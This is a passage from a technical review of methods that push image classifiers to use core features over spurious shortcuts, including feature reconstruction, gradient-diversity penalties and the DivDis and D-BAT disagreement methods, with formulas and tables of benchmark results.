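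This duplication affects the last layer even if every feature is equally reliable. In the paper's mathematical model, one property of the input appears in $d$ features and another in one. The max-margin classifier gives all $d+1$ features the same weight, so the first property has $d$ times as much influence on the score. With 26 copies of colour and 4 of shape, colour would have 6.5 times the influence of shape.

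Their solution is to require that a second, usually simple, mapping can reconstruct the features from the network's outputs. Let $f(x)$ be the features, $W$ the last layer's weights and $T$ the reconstruction. The penalty is

$$\lVert f(x)-T(W^{\top}f(x))\rVert.$$

If the output depends only on colour, $T$ can rebuild the 26 colour features but not the 4 shape features. One version of the penalty counts only the largest error in any feature, so colour gains no advantage from having many copies. In the mathematical model, this version restores equal influence to colour and shape.

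Training has three stages. The first is ordinary ERM. The second refits the last layer with the penalty while the features stay fixed. The third freezes the last layer and trains the feature extractor with the penalty. Freezing the last layer prevents the network from making reconstruction easy by discarding its shape features.

Addepalli and colleagues tested the method on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR with complete correlation between digit and photograph. To measure reliance on the photograph, they replaced the digit's features with their average over all images. Accuracy rose from 51.9% under ERM to 59.1% after the refit and 68.1% after the third stage. A network trained with random digits, so that only the photograph was useful, reached 88.5%. The features also improved, since a new last layer fitted to images with random digits reached 65.1% accuracy with the ERM features and 77.4%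 with the final ones.

This test is easier than the one by Shah and colleagues because the network has a separate feature extractor for each half of the image. The photograph's extractor can't learn the digit instead, and even ERM scores far above the 10% expected from guessing. Yunis considers this design too specific to the task to scale.

The method also works without that design. DomainBed is a collection of benchmarks in which models are trained on several kinds of images and tested on a new kind. On five of its datasets, feature reconstruction raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 66.8%, with settings chosen using only the kinds of images used in training. The gains ranged from 0.1 percentage points on one dataset to 8.0 on a dataset of wildlife photographs, where the test photographs came from new locations. SWAD, a method that averages the network's weights over the course of training,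 reached 66.9% on its own and 67.9% with feature reconstruction.

### Penalising agreement with a simpler model

Vasudeva and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, use a simple model to identify the easy feature. They train that model first, then train the final network with a penalty on the conditional mutual information between the two models' predictions. If $s$ is the simple model's prediction, $f$ the network's and $y$ the label, this is

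$$I(f;s\mid y)=\sum_{y,f,s}p(y,f,s)\,\log\frac{p(f,s\mid y)}{p(f\mid y)\,p(s\mid y)}.$$

The penalty measures how much one model's prediction reveals about the other's when the label is already known. Conditioning on the label is essential because two accurate models agree on most examples, so a penalty on all shared information would discourage the network from predicting correctly.

For example, if the simple model labels birds purely by background, it misclassifies the 56 waterbirds on land among the 1,113 in the Waterbirds training set. A network that copies its answers shares 0.29 bits of information with it per waterbird, while one that labels every waterbird correctly shares none, because its predictions don't vary within the class. Vasudeva and colleagues report better accuracy under distribution shift and on minority groups.

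This measure is much less useful when the background and the label are completely correlated. A background-only model would then label every training image correctly, so its predictions would not vary within a class. The shared information computed from hard labels would be zero even if the network copied that model exactly, though differences in confidence between images might still provide some signal.

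### Combining several runs

Training runs that start from different random weights may learn different features. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, tested whether those features are worth combining. They compared one large network with several smaller ones that had about as many parameters in total. The large network and the combined small ones did about equally well on new data from the training distribution. But a linear probe for a related task did substantially better on the small networks' concatenated features than on the large network's features. Yunis notes that this held across several architectures and for self-supervised training.

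This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' failed ensembles, whose members all learned the same linear rule. Differences in the data probably explain much of the discrepancy. ImageNet contains many useful features of roughly similar difficulty, and separate runs can learn different ones, as they did when Shah and colleagues used data with equally simple features. If one feature is much easier than the rest, every run finds it. Another difference is that Shah and colleagues combined the members' predictions, while Zhang and Bottou fitted a new classifier with labels from the new task, which can use features that the original classifiers ignored.

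Yunis tried to make successive runs learn different things even when one feature dominates. The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which breaks each weight matrix into a list of directions ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. The strongest directions carry most of what the network has learned. After each run, Yunis saves the top three input directions of every weight matrix except the last, as columns of a matrix $V$, and starts again from new random weights. Every gradient then loses its component along the saved directions:

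$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I-VV^{\top}).$$

The weights undergo the same projection. On MNIST-CIFAR, the strongest first-layer directions in the first run were digit detectors. Later runs relied on finer curves in the digits and increasingly on the photograph. To measure this, Yunis swapped one half of each test image for an example from the other class and kept the label. In the first run, swapping the digits caused an error rate of nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs changed almost nothing. In late runs, swapping the photographs caused error rates of 60% or more.

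So a network can learn to use the photograph even with complete correlation and no outside information, but the error on ordinary test images also rises because the method has removed much of the digit signal. It is also impossible to tell from the training labels which of the 50 runs learned the core feature. A probe on the middle layers of five late networks recovered the photograph's class with 69.3% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for five early ones, a difference about the size of the variation between repetitions. Concatenation alone probably does little here, since 65.1% is not far above the 61.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with a different architecture from a network that had never seen the photographs.

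The projection did not help on larger networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on 10 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and fitted linear probes for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Features given to the probe | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten independent runs | 29.8% |
| Ten runs with projection | 30.4% |
| Ten runs with a similarity penalty | 35.7% |

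Two networks can use perpendicular weight directions and still represent the same information, for instance by storing it in a different order. The projected networks' features were in fact about as similar to one another as those of the independent runs. Yunis therefore penalised that similarity directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of images, let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity between images $i$ and $j$ in one network's centred features, and $L_{ij}$ the same for another network. Then

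$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Reordering a network's features doesn't change its CKA with another network, so a network can lower CKA only by changing which images it represents as similar. Penalizing each new network's CKA with an earlier one produced the gain of 5.9 points over independent runs. The same penalty produced no gain in language models.

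The comparison with the wide network is less controlled, because the probe gets 5,120 features from ten ResNet-18s and only 2,048 from the wide network. The comparison between the two ensembles doesn't have this problem, but Yunis reports the best result from a search over layers and penalty strengths, settings that independent runs don't have. These experiments measure transfer to a new task with new labels, not whether a classifier would stop relying on a shortcut.

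### Is a higher learning rate enough?

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the robustness these methods are meant to provide can come from an ordinary training setting, a large learning rate. The learning rate is the size of the step that SGD takes after each batch. Large steps make the network's logits grow quickly while it still relies mainly on the spurious feature, so it becomes confidently wrong about the counterexamples.

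Suppose one image in 40 is a counterexample and the network classifies only by the spurious feature. If the logits give every image a margin of 1 in favour of the spurious answer, the counterexamples account for about 10% of the total loss. If the margin is 5, they account for 95%. High learning rates therefore reweight the data much as Learning from Failure does, but without a second network. In the experiments, the counterexamples' peak share of the loss during training strongly predicted final accuracy.

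These are the lowest and highest test accuracies that Barsbey and colleagues found across learning rates. The CelebA figures are for the worst group, and the others are for test sets without the spurious correlation. Each Double MNIST image shows two digits side by side, and the brighter one is the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
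| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The gains on the digit datasets are large, but the range of learning rates is very wide. On CelebA it runs from 0.0000001 to 0.0001, so the lowest accuracy may not be a realistic baseline, and even the highest is poor. Tuning other settings also gave similar results in a separate comparison on Colored MNIST, where tuning the learning rate gave up to 92.2% accuracy, tuning the momentum gave 91.2%, and changing the batch size gave 90.3%. Barsbey and colleagues' stronger claim is that high learning rates also produce networks that keep their accuracy after some of their neurons are pruned.

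Their mechanism needs counterexamples because the higher learning rate works by amplifying them. All their spurious-correlation datasets contain some, including their version of MNIST-CIFAR, where 10% of the training images break the link between digit and label. The results therefore don't show that a higher learning rate would help with the complete correlation that Shah and colleagues studied. When counterexamples exist, a badly chosen learning rate can make ERM look much worse than it is, so a new method should have to beat well-tuned ERM.

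## Does penalising similar input gradients make models use different features?

Yunis's projection made successive networks use perpendicular weights, yet on ImageNet the networks still represented much the same information. An alternative is to train several models at once and penalise any pair whose scores depend on the same parts of the input. On small synthetic images, this finds features that ordinary training misses. On larger images, however, the models can satisfy the penalty by using different pixels of the same object. A later version prevents this but needs unlabelled data.

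### What an input gradient shows

Let $f(x)$ be a model's score for one class on the input $x$. The input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ has one entry per input number, such as a pixel's brightness, and each entry gives the rate at which the score changes as that number increases. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, that pixel's entry is 5. An entry of zero means that a small change to the pixel has no effect on the score for this image, though a large change, such as swapping the whole digit, could still change it.

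If two models rely on different parts of an image, the large entries of their input gradients should be in different places, and the dot product of the gradients should be close to zero. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, used this idea to train several models together, penalising the squared cosine of the angle between each pair's gradients. In one test, any of four rules could determine the labels, and each rule used a separate pair of the eight inputs. An ordinary network learned a blend of the rules, while four networks trained with the penalty each learned one of them.

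A follow-up paper explains why the dot product is the right quantity. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, consider a small step $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises model $g$'s score fastest. The effect on model $f$ is

$$f(x+\epsilon\nabla g(x))-f(x)\approx\epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x).$$

If the dot product is zero, the change that matters most to $g$ makes no difference to $f$.

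Ross and colleagues tested ensembles on tables of measurements, training on the half of the data closest to the centre and testing on the rest. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On radar data, AUC rose from 0.87 for ordinary ensembles to 0.96 with the penalty, but on sonar data it stayed at 0.81. When they predicted deaths in intensive care from 1,000 patient visits, AUC rose from 0.684 to 0.711. With more than a million visits, it was 0.750 with or without the penalty. They suspect the penalty helps more on small or restricted datasets because more rules fit the data.

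### The loss for a diverse collection

In their 2021 paper on evading the simplicity bias, Teney and colleagues arrived at a very similar penalty independently and applied it to images. They train $n$ models $g_1,\dots,g_n$ in parallel and minimise

$$\sum_{i}\mathcal{R}(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\sum_{k}\nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(g_i)$ is model $i$'s classification loss and $h_k$ is training example $k$, either as pixels or as features from a pretrained network. The gradient is of the model's highest class score. The penalty needs no group labels or target data.

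An example with two linear classifiers illustrates the penalty's effect. Each image has two numbers, one for the background and one for the bird, with +1 for water and −1 for land. The training set has a waterbird on water, (+1, +1), and a landbird on land, (−1, −1). A linear classifier's input gradient is its weight vector, whatever the image.

| Pair | Weights of A | Weights of B | Dot product | Loss per image, each model | Scores for a waterbird on land |
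|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.31 | −1 and −1 |
| Orthogonal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.31 | −1 and +1 |
| Opposed | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | −4 | 0.31 | −3 and +3 |

All three pairs fit the training images equally well, so ERM does not favour any of them. With the penalty, the orthogonal pair scores better than the parallel one, and one of its members classifies by the bird. The opposed pair scores better still, because a plain dot product can be negative. This is undesirable, because each member of that pair uses one feature and treats the other as evidence for the wrong class. The squared cosine would penalise the opposed pair, but Teney and colleagues found that cosine distances worked no better.

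The penalty applies only at training points, where all the models should agree on the label. Its effect elsewhere follows from a first-order Taylor expansion. For an input $h$ near a training example $h_k$,

$$g_i(h)\approx g_i(h_k)+(h-h_k)\cdot\nabla g_i(h_k).$$

The classification loss makes the first term nearly the same for every model, so two models' predictions differ by about

$$(h-h_k)\cdot\left(\nabla g_1(h_k)-\nabla g_2(h_k)\right).$$

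The difference between the two models' predictions grows with distance from the training data only if real inputs vary in a direction where the models' gradients differ, and the penalty doesn't ensure that they do.

### Four features in one image

To test the method, Teney and colleagues extended MNIST-CIFAR to collages of four blocks: a handwritten 0 or 1, a house number 0 or 1 (from the SVHN dataset), a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. In the training set, all four blocks always match the label. Each of the four test sets keeps one block matched to the label and randomises the other three, so a model that relies on the handwritten digit scores nearly 100% on one test set and 50% on the rest.

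The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set, in percent. The upper bounds come from networks trained on data in which only that block predicts the label.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| Dropout | 98.7 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 65.3 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 98.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 62.3 |
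| Spectral decoupling | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 62.4 |
| 8 diversified models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| 32 diversified models | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

With 32 models, the penalty closes about two thirds of the gap between ordinary training and the upper bound. Almost none of this gain comes from picking the best of 32 models by test accuracy, since the best of 32 ordinary models is still at chance on three of the test sets. However, no single model averages 76.9% across the four test sets. The collection contains four kinds of model, each good at a different test set. For example, the model that does best on house numbers scores about 50% on the other three.

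The other regularisers probably fail because each acts on one model at a time. A model that uses only the digit can satisfy them, and they don't push it towards other features when another model already uses the digit. Jacobian regularisation penalises large input gradients, which favours smooth functions, but a function can be smooth and still depend only on the digit. Spectral decoupling has little to correct if the digit is about equally clear in every image. Dropout hides random pixels, so it sometimes hides useful parts of the digit, which may be why it helps a little.

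Training the models together also mattered. When Teney and colleagues trained them one after another, each new model used another pixel of the digit, never a different block.

### Natural images, and a choice made with test labels

The gains on natural images are smaller. They were tested on BAR, the photographs of six actions in their typical places, and on PACS, which has seven object classes in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). For PACS, models are trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, and the figures are averages over the four test styles. Both tests diversified sets of 64 small classifiers on top of a frozen pretrained network.

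| Accuracy (%) | BAR, ordinary | BAR, diversified | PACS, ordinary | PACS, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single model | 62.0 | 64.4 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| Ensemble of all 64 | 63.1 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| Best model, chosen with test labels | 64.9 | 67.1 | 82.9 | 84.2 |

On BAR the typical model improved as much as the best one, so the gain doesn't depend on selecting the best model. It may not depend on diversity either. Spectral decoupling, applied to the same 64 classifiers, gave 64.3% for the typical model and 67.0% for the best, and Jacobian regularisation also reached 67.0% for the best. The penalty on similar gradients can also shrink the gradients, much as Jacobian regularisation does, which could account for most of the improvement. The evidence for diversity is stronger on PACS. With art paintings as the test style, the best diversified model reached 86.8%, compared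 with 85.8% for Jacobian regularisation and 85.2% for spectral decoupling.

Teney and colleagues defend using test labels to pick the best model, which looks like cheating. They argue that choosing between the models requires outside information in any case, so they report the accuracy that a perfect choice would give. This is the most that any selection method could achieve, including methods not yet invented. They add that other methods for PACS were also selected by test performance, though less openly, because researchers don't publish methods that fail on the test set.

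To check whether the chosen model merely suited the PACS test images, they also used the model that did best on PACS art paintings to detect horses and people in another dataset, VLCS. Its AUC was 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the best ordinary model and 76.3% for the best alternative regulariser. This is good evidence that the chosen model is better, though the check covers only one test style and two classes.

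I think the defence succeeds as far as it goes.

The argument about outside information is sound, but a best-of-64 figure is the accuracy of the best model in the collection, which a user still has to find. With 100 labelled target images, an accuracy near 66% has a standard error of about 4.7 points, more than twice the gain on BAR. Comparing models on the same images reduces the error, but a user with so few images could still easily miss a two-point difference. A small labelled set would be enough for the collages, where a model that uses the house number beats one that doesn't by 30 points. Teney and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty on BAR by test accuracy. They did the same for the rival regularisers, so the comparison is fair, but all the figures are optimistic.

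### Different pixels, same concept

The method did much worse in a later test. *Diversify and Disambiguate* compared pairs of models on its own version of Waterbirds, which has no counterexamples. The paper's reimplementation of the gradient penalty reached 33.4% worst-group accuracy, no better than the 34.8% of an ordinary two-model ensemble.

Two models is a harsh test for a method that used 8 to 96 models on the collages, and the reimplementation came from a paper proposing a competing method, which penalises similar predictions instead. But the reimplementation did work on the original collages, where 16 models reached 86.3% on house numbers and 65.9% on clothing. On collages 32 pixels high and wide instead of 16, 16 models scored 49.6% and 52.0%, even though the larger images show the objects more clearly, which should make the features easier to learn.

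The likely reason is that larger images offer more ways to make gradients orthogonal without changing what the models recognise. Suppose two models respond equally to one pixel of the digit, with a gradient entry of 1. Model A also has an entry of 0.1 for each of 100 border pixels, and model B has −0.1 for each. The dot product is

$$1\times1+100\times(0.1\times(-0.1))=0.$$

If the border is black in every image, the two models make the same predictions and satisfy the penalty. Yunis raises a similar concern that small weight entries can offset large shared ones.

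Ross and colleagues had already seen in 2018 that networks trained on handwritten digits put very large gradients on pixels that never change. They also warned that two models could use different pixels of the same object, such as alternate ones. Both would then recognise the same digit, even though their gradients don't overlap.

Training a shared feature extractor along with the classifiers gives them another way to avoid the penalty without using different features. The extractor can copy the digit into several channels, and each classifier can use a different copy. In the *Diversify and Disambiguate* experiments, 16 classifiers with shared weights scored 99.7% on the digit and about 50% on everything else. The BAR and PACS experiments avoided this by keeping the extractor frozen.

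### Restricting gradients to realistic changes

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, try to close the loophole by making models respond only to changes that occur in real images. Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, known as the data manifold. The method works as follows:

1. Collect unlabeled images, ideally of the kind expected in the target data, and fit a model of how they vary. This can be a principal component analysis or an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.
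2. Train several classifiers together with the squared-cosine penalty, plus a penalty on the part of each gradient that points away from realistic changes:

$$\lVert\mathrm{proj}(\nabla f(x))-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2.$$

3. Remove both penalties and fine-tune each classifier on the pixels where its gradient is larger than every other classifier's.

In the example with the black border, the new penalty pushes the gradients' border entries towards zero because the border never varies. The two gradients then overlap on the digit pixel, and the squared-cosine penalty can discourage this overlap.

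The collages have 256 pixels, which leaves room for 256 mutually orthogonal gradients, but the images vary in only about 24 independent directions by the paper's estimate. The method should therefore support at most about 24 distinct models. It worked well with 4 to 24 and got worse beyond that, as predicted. These are the average accuracies of the best models on the four test sets:

| Training | Models | Average (%) |
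|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8 | 62.5 |
| Dot-product penalty | 8 | 64.2 |
| Dot-product penalty | 128 | 79.2 |
| Squared cosine | 8 | 63.0 |
| Squared cosine and realistic gradients | 8 | 76.2 |
| The same with fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8 |
| Upper bound | | 85.5 |

The dot-product penalty with 8 models reached 73.7% in the 2021 paper but only 64.2% on the 2022 collages. The 2022 paper shrank the images with a different method and adjusted their contrast, so the original penalty seems sensitive to image preparation as well as to resolution.

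The improvement required extra data. The 2021 method trained only on source data, while this one learned its realistic directions from unlabeled images that included the test collages, with all their new combinations of blocks. Ross and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy in 2018, applying the penalty to an autoencoder's compressed features. Their autoencoder also trained on more varied images than the classifiers did.

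Results on real data are mixed. On yes-or-no questions about photographs, the best of three models improved from 66.5% to 72.5% on questions with unusual answers. On all question types together, three models brought no improvement.

On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, Teney and colleagues trained 12 linear classifiers on the features of a frozen network. The best one reached 82.5% accuracy at the test hospital, compared with 68.4% under ERM. That gain of 14.1 points is for one of ten pretrained networks. Across all ten, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points and averaged 6.8. The classifiers that did best at the validation hospital were typically not the best at the test hospital, which made it hard to choose one. Labels for 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, were enough to rank the classifiers almost perfectly.

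## What happens when models are trained to disagree on unlabeled data?

The gradient penalty encourages models to depend on different parts of the input, but they can satisfy it by using different pixels of the same digit. Two methods from 2022 instead train several classifiers to fit the source labels while making different predictions on unlabeled images. For example, a classifier that uses the background and one that uses the bird agree on a waterbird on water but disagree on a waterbird on land. Both methods can find the harder feature even when the cues are completely correlated in the source data, a setting where ERM, Group DRO and JTT usually fail. However, they need unlabeled images in which the cues conflict, and outside information to choose between the resulting classifiers.

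### The two losses

DivDis, the method from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains one network with a shared feature extractor and several heads, usually two. Each training step uses a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabeled target images, and minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\hat y_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\right).$$

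The first term is each head's ordinary classification loss on the source images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target images:

$$I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of target images that head $i$ labels $a$ and head $j$ labels $b$, and $p_i(a)$ is the share that head $i$ labels $a$. The mutual information is zero if knowing one head's label doesn't help predict the other's.

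A head could also reach zero by labeling every target image a landbird, since a constant answer carries no information. The third term prevents this by keeping each head's label proportions near a prior $p(y)$, which can be the proportions in the source data. Removing the term lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on a completely correlated version of Waterbirds but made no clear difference on a similar CelebA task. A training step takes about twice as much computation as under ERM because the network processes two batches, and extra heads add little.

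D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after another. The first, $h_1$, learns by ERM. The second, $h_2$, minimises its classification loss on the source images plus $\alpha$ times the following loss on each unlabeled image:

$$\mathcal{A}(h_1,h_2)=-\log\left(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\right).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to "waterbird". The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the networks' answers would differ if each network sampled its answer from its own probabilities. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats one network's predicted class as the first option and combines all the other classes into the second.

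Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks at once, but this was less stable and tended to produce two fairly complicated classifiers, losing the simplest one. The simplest classifier is worth keeping because the simplest feature is sometimes the core one.

### Independent or opposed?

The two losses reward different kinds of disagreement. In the table below, heads A and B each label half of the unlabeled images "waterbird". The middle columns give the share of images with each combination of labels.

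| Heads | Both "waterbird" | Only A | Only B | Both "landbird" | Mutual information | D-BAT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.69 | 3.92 |
| Independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 1.97 |
| Opposed | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.02 |

For the copies, each non-zero cell contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.35 to the mutual information, for a total of 0.69. The last column assumes each head assigns its answer a probability of 99%, because the D-BAT loss would be infinite for two completely certain copies. Where the heads agree, the probability of different answers is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, and the loss is 3.92. Where they differ, the probability is 0.9802 and the loss is 0.02.

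Both losses penalise heads that make the same predictions, but DivDis rewards independent predictions while D-BAT rewards opposite ones. *Diversify and Disambiguate* argues against rewarding opposite predictions because the heads may still use the same feature. Suppose head A answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and head B does the same on source images but the reverse on target images. B then fits every source label and contradicts A on every target image, but both heads use only the background.

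This can happen only if B can tell source images from target images, for example by the staining in tissue samples from another hospital. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning another feature. Larger networks find such shortcuts more easily and needed a smaller $\alpha$. Across the experiments, $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to 0.000001.

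One objection to DivDis is that minimising mutual information can rule out the right pair of heads. If the background and bird cues conflict in every unlabeled image, a head that uses the background and a head that uses the bird always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then as high as that of two identical heads, so DivDis would avoid this pair. In a toy example with two features, minimising mutual information produced a classifier that mixed both features, while maximising disagreement produced one that used only the second.

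This objection holds only for some unlabeled data. The toy example contained only points on which the two features conflict, but the target data in the original DivDis example also include points on which they agree. With equal numbers of both, the two correct classifiers are independent, so their mutual information is zero. This case is harder for D-BAT, because its loss also rewards disagreement on images of waterbirds on water, where both classifiers should give the same answer. Only the classification loss on similar source images counteracts this, which is another reason to keep $\alpha$ small. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) examines this dependence on the unlabeled data.

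D-BAT's loss has the advantage of working with small batches because it is a sum over individual images, whereas a reliable estimate of mutual information needs many images at once.

### Disagreement as a worst-case estimate of error

D-BAT's loss comes from an attempt to bound a network's error on the target data without target labels. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that fit the source labels, and assume that one of them, $h^*$, is also right on the target data. The target error of $h_1$ is then the share of target images on which it disagrees with $h^*$. Nobody knows which classifier $h^*$ is, but this share can't exceed the largest disagreement that any member of the set can reach:

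$$\mathrm{err}_T(h_1)=\mathrm{dis}_T(h_1,h^*)\le\max_{h_2\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{dis}_T(h_1,h_2).$$

Theorists of domain adaptation call this kind of maximum a discrepancy. The usual definition takes the maximum over all classifiers, but restricting it to those that fit the source labels gives a tighter bound. One can find this restricted maximum by training $h_2$ to fit the source labels and disagree with $h_1$ as much as possible. D-BAT replaces the strict requirement to fit the source labels with a weighted sum of the two goals.

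If $h_2$ disagrees with $h_1$ on only a few target images despite being trained to disagree, the error of $h_1$ is probably small. If it disagrees on many, $h_2$ is a serious alternative to $h_1$. But a very flexible network could fit the source labels and disagree on almost every target image, so this estimate of the error is only informative if something limits what $h_2$ can learn. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) applies similar reasoning to a model that has already been trained. It trains a second classifier to disagree with the model more on target data than on source data, and uses the difference in disagreement to bound the model's target error.

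Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a simple case where the input consists of two binary features, $C$ and $S$, which both equal the label in the source data. The first network uses $C$, and the unlabeled data contain only inputs where $C$ and $S$ differ. To disagree with the first network on these inputs, the second must output 0 when $C=1$ and $S=0$, and 1 when $C=0$ and $S=1$. The source labels determine its output when $C$ and $S$ are equal, so the second network always outputs $S$.

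The proof doesn't address opposed heads. With only two binary inputs, a network that used $C$ on source data and reversed it on target data would give the same outputs as one that used $S$. The two networks differ only when the input contains another feature, such as staining, that separates source from target.

Training also has to use a smooth substitute for disagreement, because a count of different answers has no useful gradient. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two substitutes from related work can fail with more than two classes, even with unlimited data. Suppose there are five classes and an input is twice as common in the target data as in the source data. The critic should disagree with the model on this input. But one of the two substitutes is lowest when the critic gives the model's answer a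 probability of 1/3 and each other class 1/6, so the critic still agrees.

For two classes, both substitutes are sound, and D-BAT's loss is identical to them when the first network is completely certain. Marchant and colleagues point out that D-BAT has no formal guarantee in general.

### Choosing a head

*Diversify and Disambiguate* describes three ways to choose between the trained heads:

- Label the target images on which the heads differ most, measured by the sum of $|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$ over all pairs, and keep the head with the highest accuracy on them.
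- Label random target images. This takes more labels, but people can collect them before training.
- Compare heat maps, which show the regions of a source image that influence each head's answer.

With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on any image where they disagree, so a single label can be enough to pick the better head. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough when it went to the image where the heads disagreed most. Labelling random images also worked but took about 32 labels, because labels on images where the heads agree don't help choose between them.

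The paper also gives an upper limit on the number of random labels needed. If the best of $N$ heads has a target error $\Delta$ lower than the next best, the following number of labels identifies it with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m=\frac{2\left(\ln 2N-\ln\delta\right)}{\Delta^2}.$$

For two heads, a gap of 25 points and 95% certainty, this gives about 140 labels. With 20 heads it gives about 214, so adding heads requires relatively few extra labels as long as the gap stays the same. Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels.

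Heat maps need no target labels. On MNIST-CIFAR, both heads made the same prediction for a source image, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the photograph. Someone still has to know which region should matter. The maps would also be less useful if both cues occupied the same pixels, as colour and shape do in Colored MNIST.

Choosing a head also takes far fewer labels than training one. On completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labeled target images had higher worst-group accuracy than two alternatives with 128. One alternative added the labeled images to the ERM training set, and the other, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), refitted the last layer on them. DFR has to fit a weight for every feature, while DivDis only chooses between two trained heads. But DivDis had also trained on unlabeled target images, about 1,200 for Waterbirds, and the alternatives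 had not, so the comparison shows that DivDis needs fewer labels but not that it needs less target data.

### Results under complete correlation

*Diversify and Disambiguate* used the original validation sets, without their labels, as target data for the versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI that have no counterexamples. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent. For CelebA, the first attribute is the label and the second is the spurious one.

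| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractive, smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA: heavy makeup, big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

DivDis had the highest accuracy in five of the six tests, often by a wide margin. It did worse than ERM in the wavy-hair test, where high cheekbones were apparently not much of a shortcut, since ERM already reached 71.9% on the worst group.

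The 7.0% for ERM on Waterbirds looks unusually low. Kirichenko and colleagues got 38.4% from a network trained on birds whose backgrounds always matched, and an ordinary two-model ensemble in the DivDis experiments reached 34.8%. DivDis still beats both of these higher figures by more than 40 points. Selecting the better model from an ordinary ensemble with target labels gave only 36.0%, so most of the gain comes from training the heads to differ.

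On MNIST-CIFAR with complete correlation, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, while ERM, Group DRO and JTT did no better than guessing. DivDis also found more than two features on the larger version of the four-block collages. With four heads, it reached 73.0% accuracy on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing, but did little better than guessing on vehicles, at 52.7%. The reimplemented gradient penalty found only the digit on the same collages.

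In a two-dimensional example, both heads first learn roughly the classifier that ERM would find, and the classification loss falls while the mutual information rises. After about 100 steps, the mutual information starts to fall too, and the heads move towards different features.

D-BAT's main experiments used two networks, and the unlabeled images either came from the test distribution or were of a different kind. In the second case, the lower half of the MNIST-CIFAR images, for instance, showed animals and other objects but no cars or trucks. The table gives the test accuracy of the better network, chosen on a labelled validation set. The first three datasets have complete correlations.

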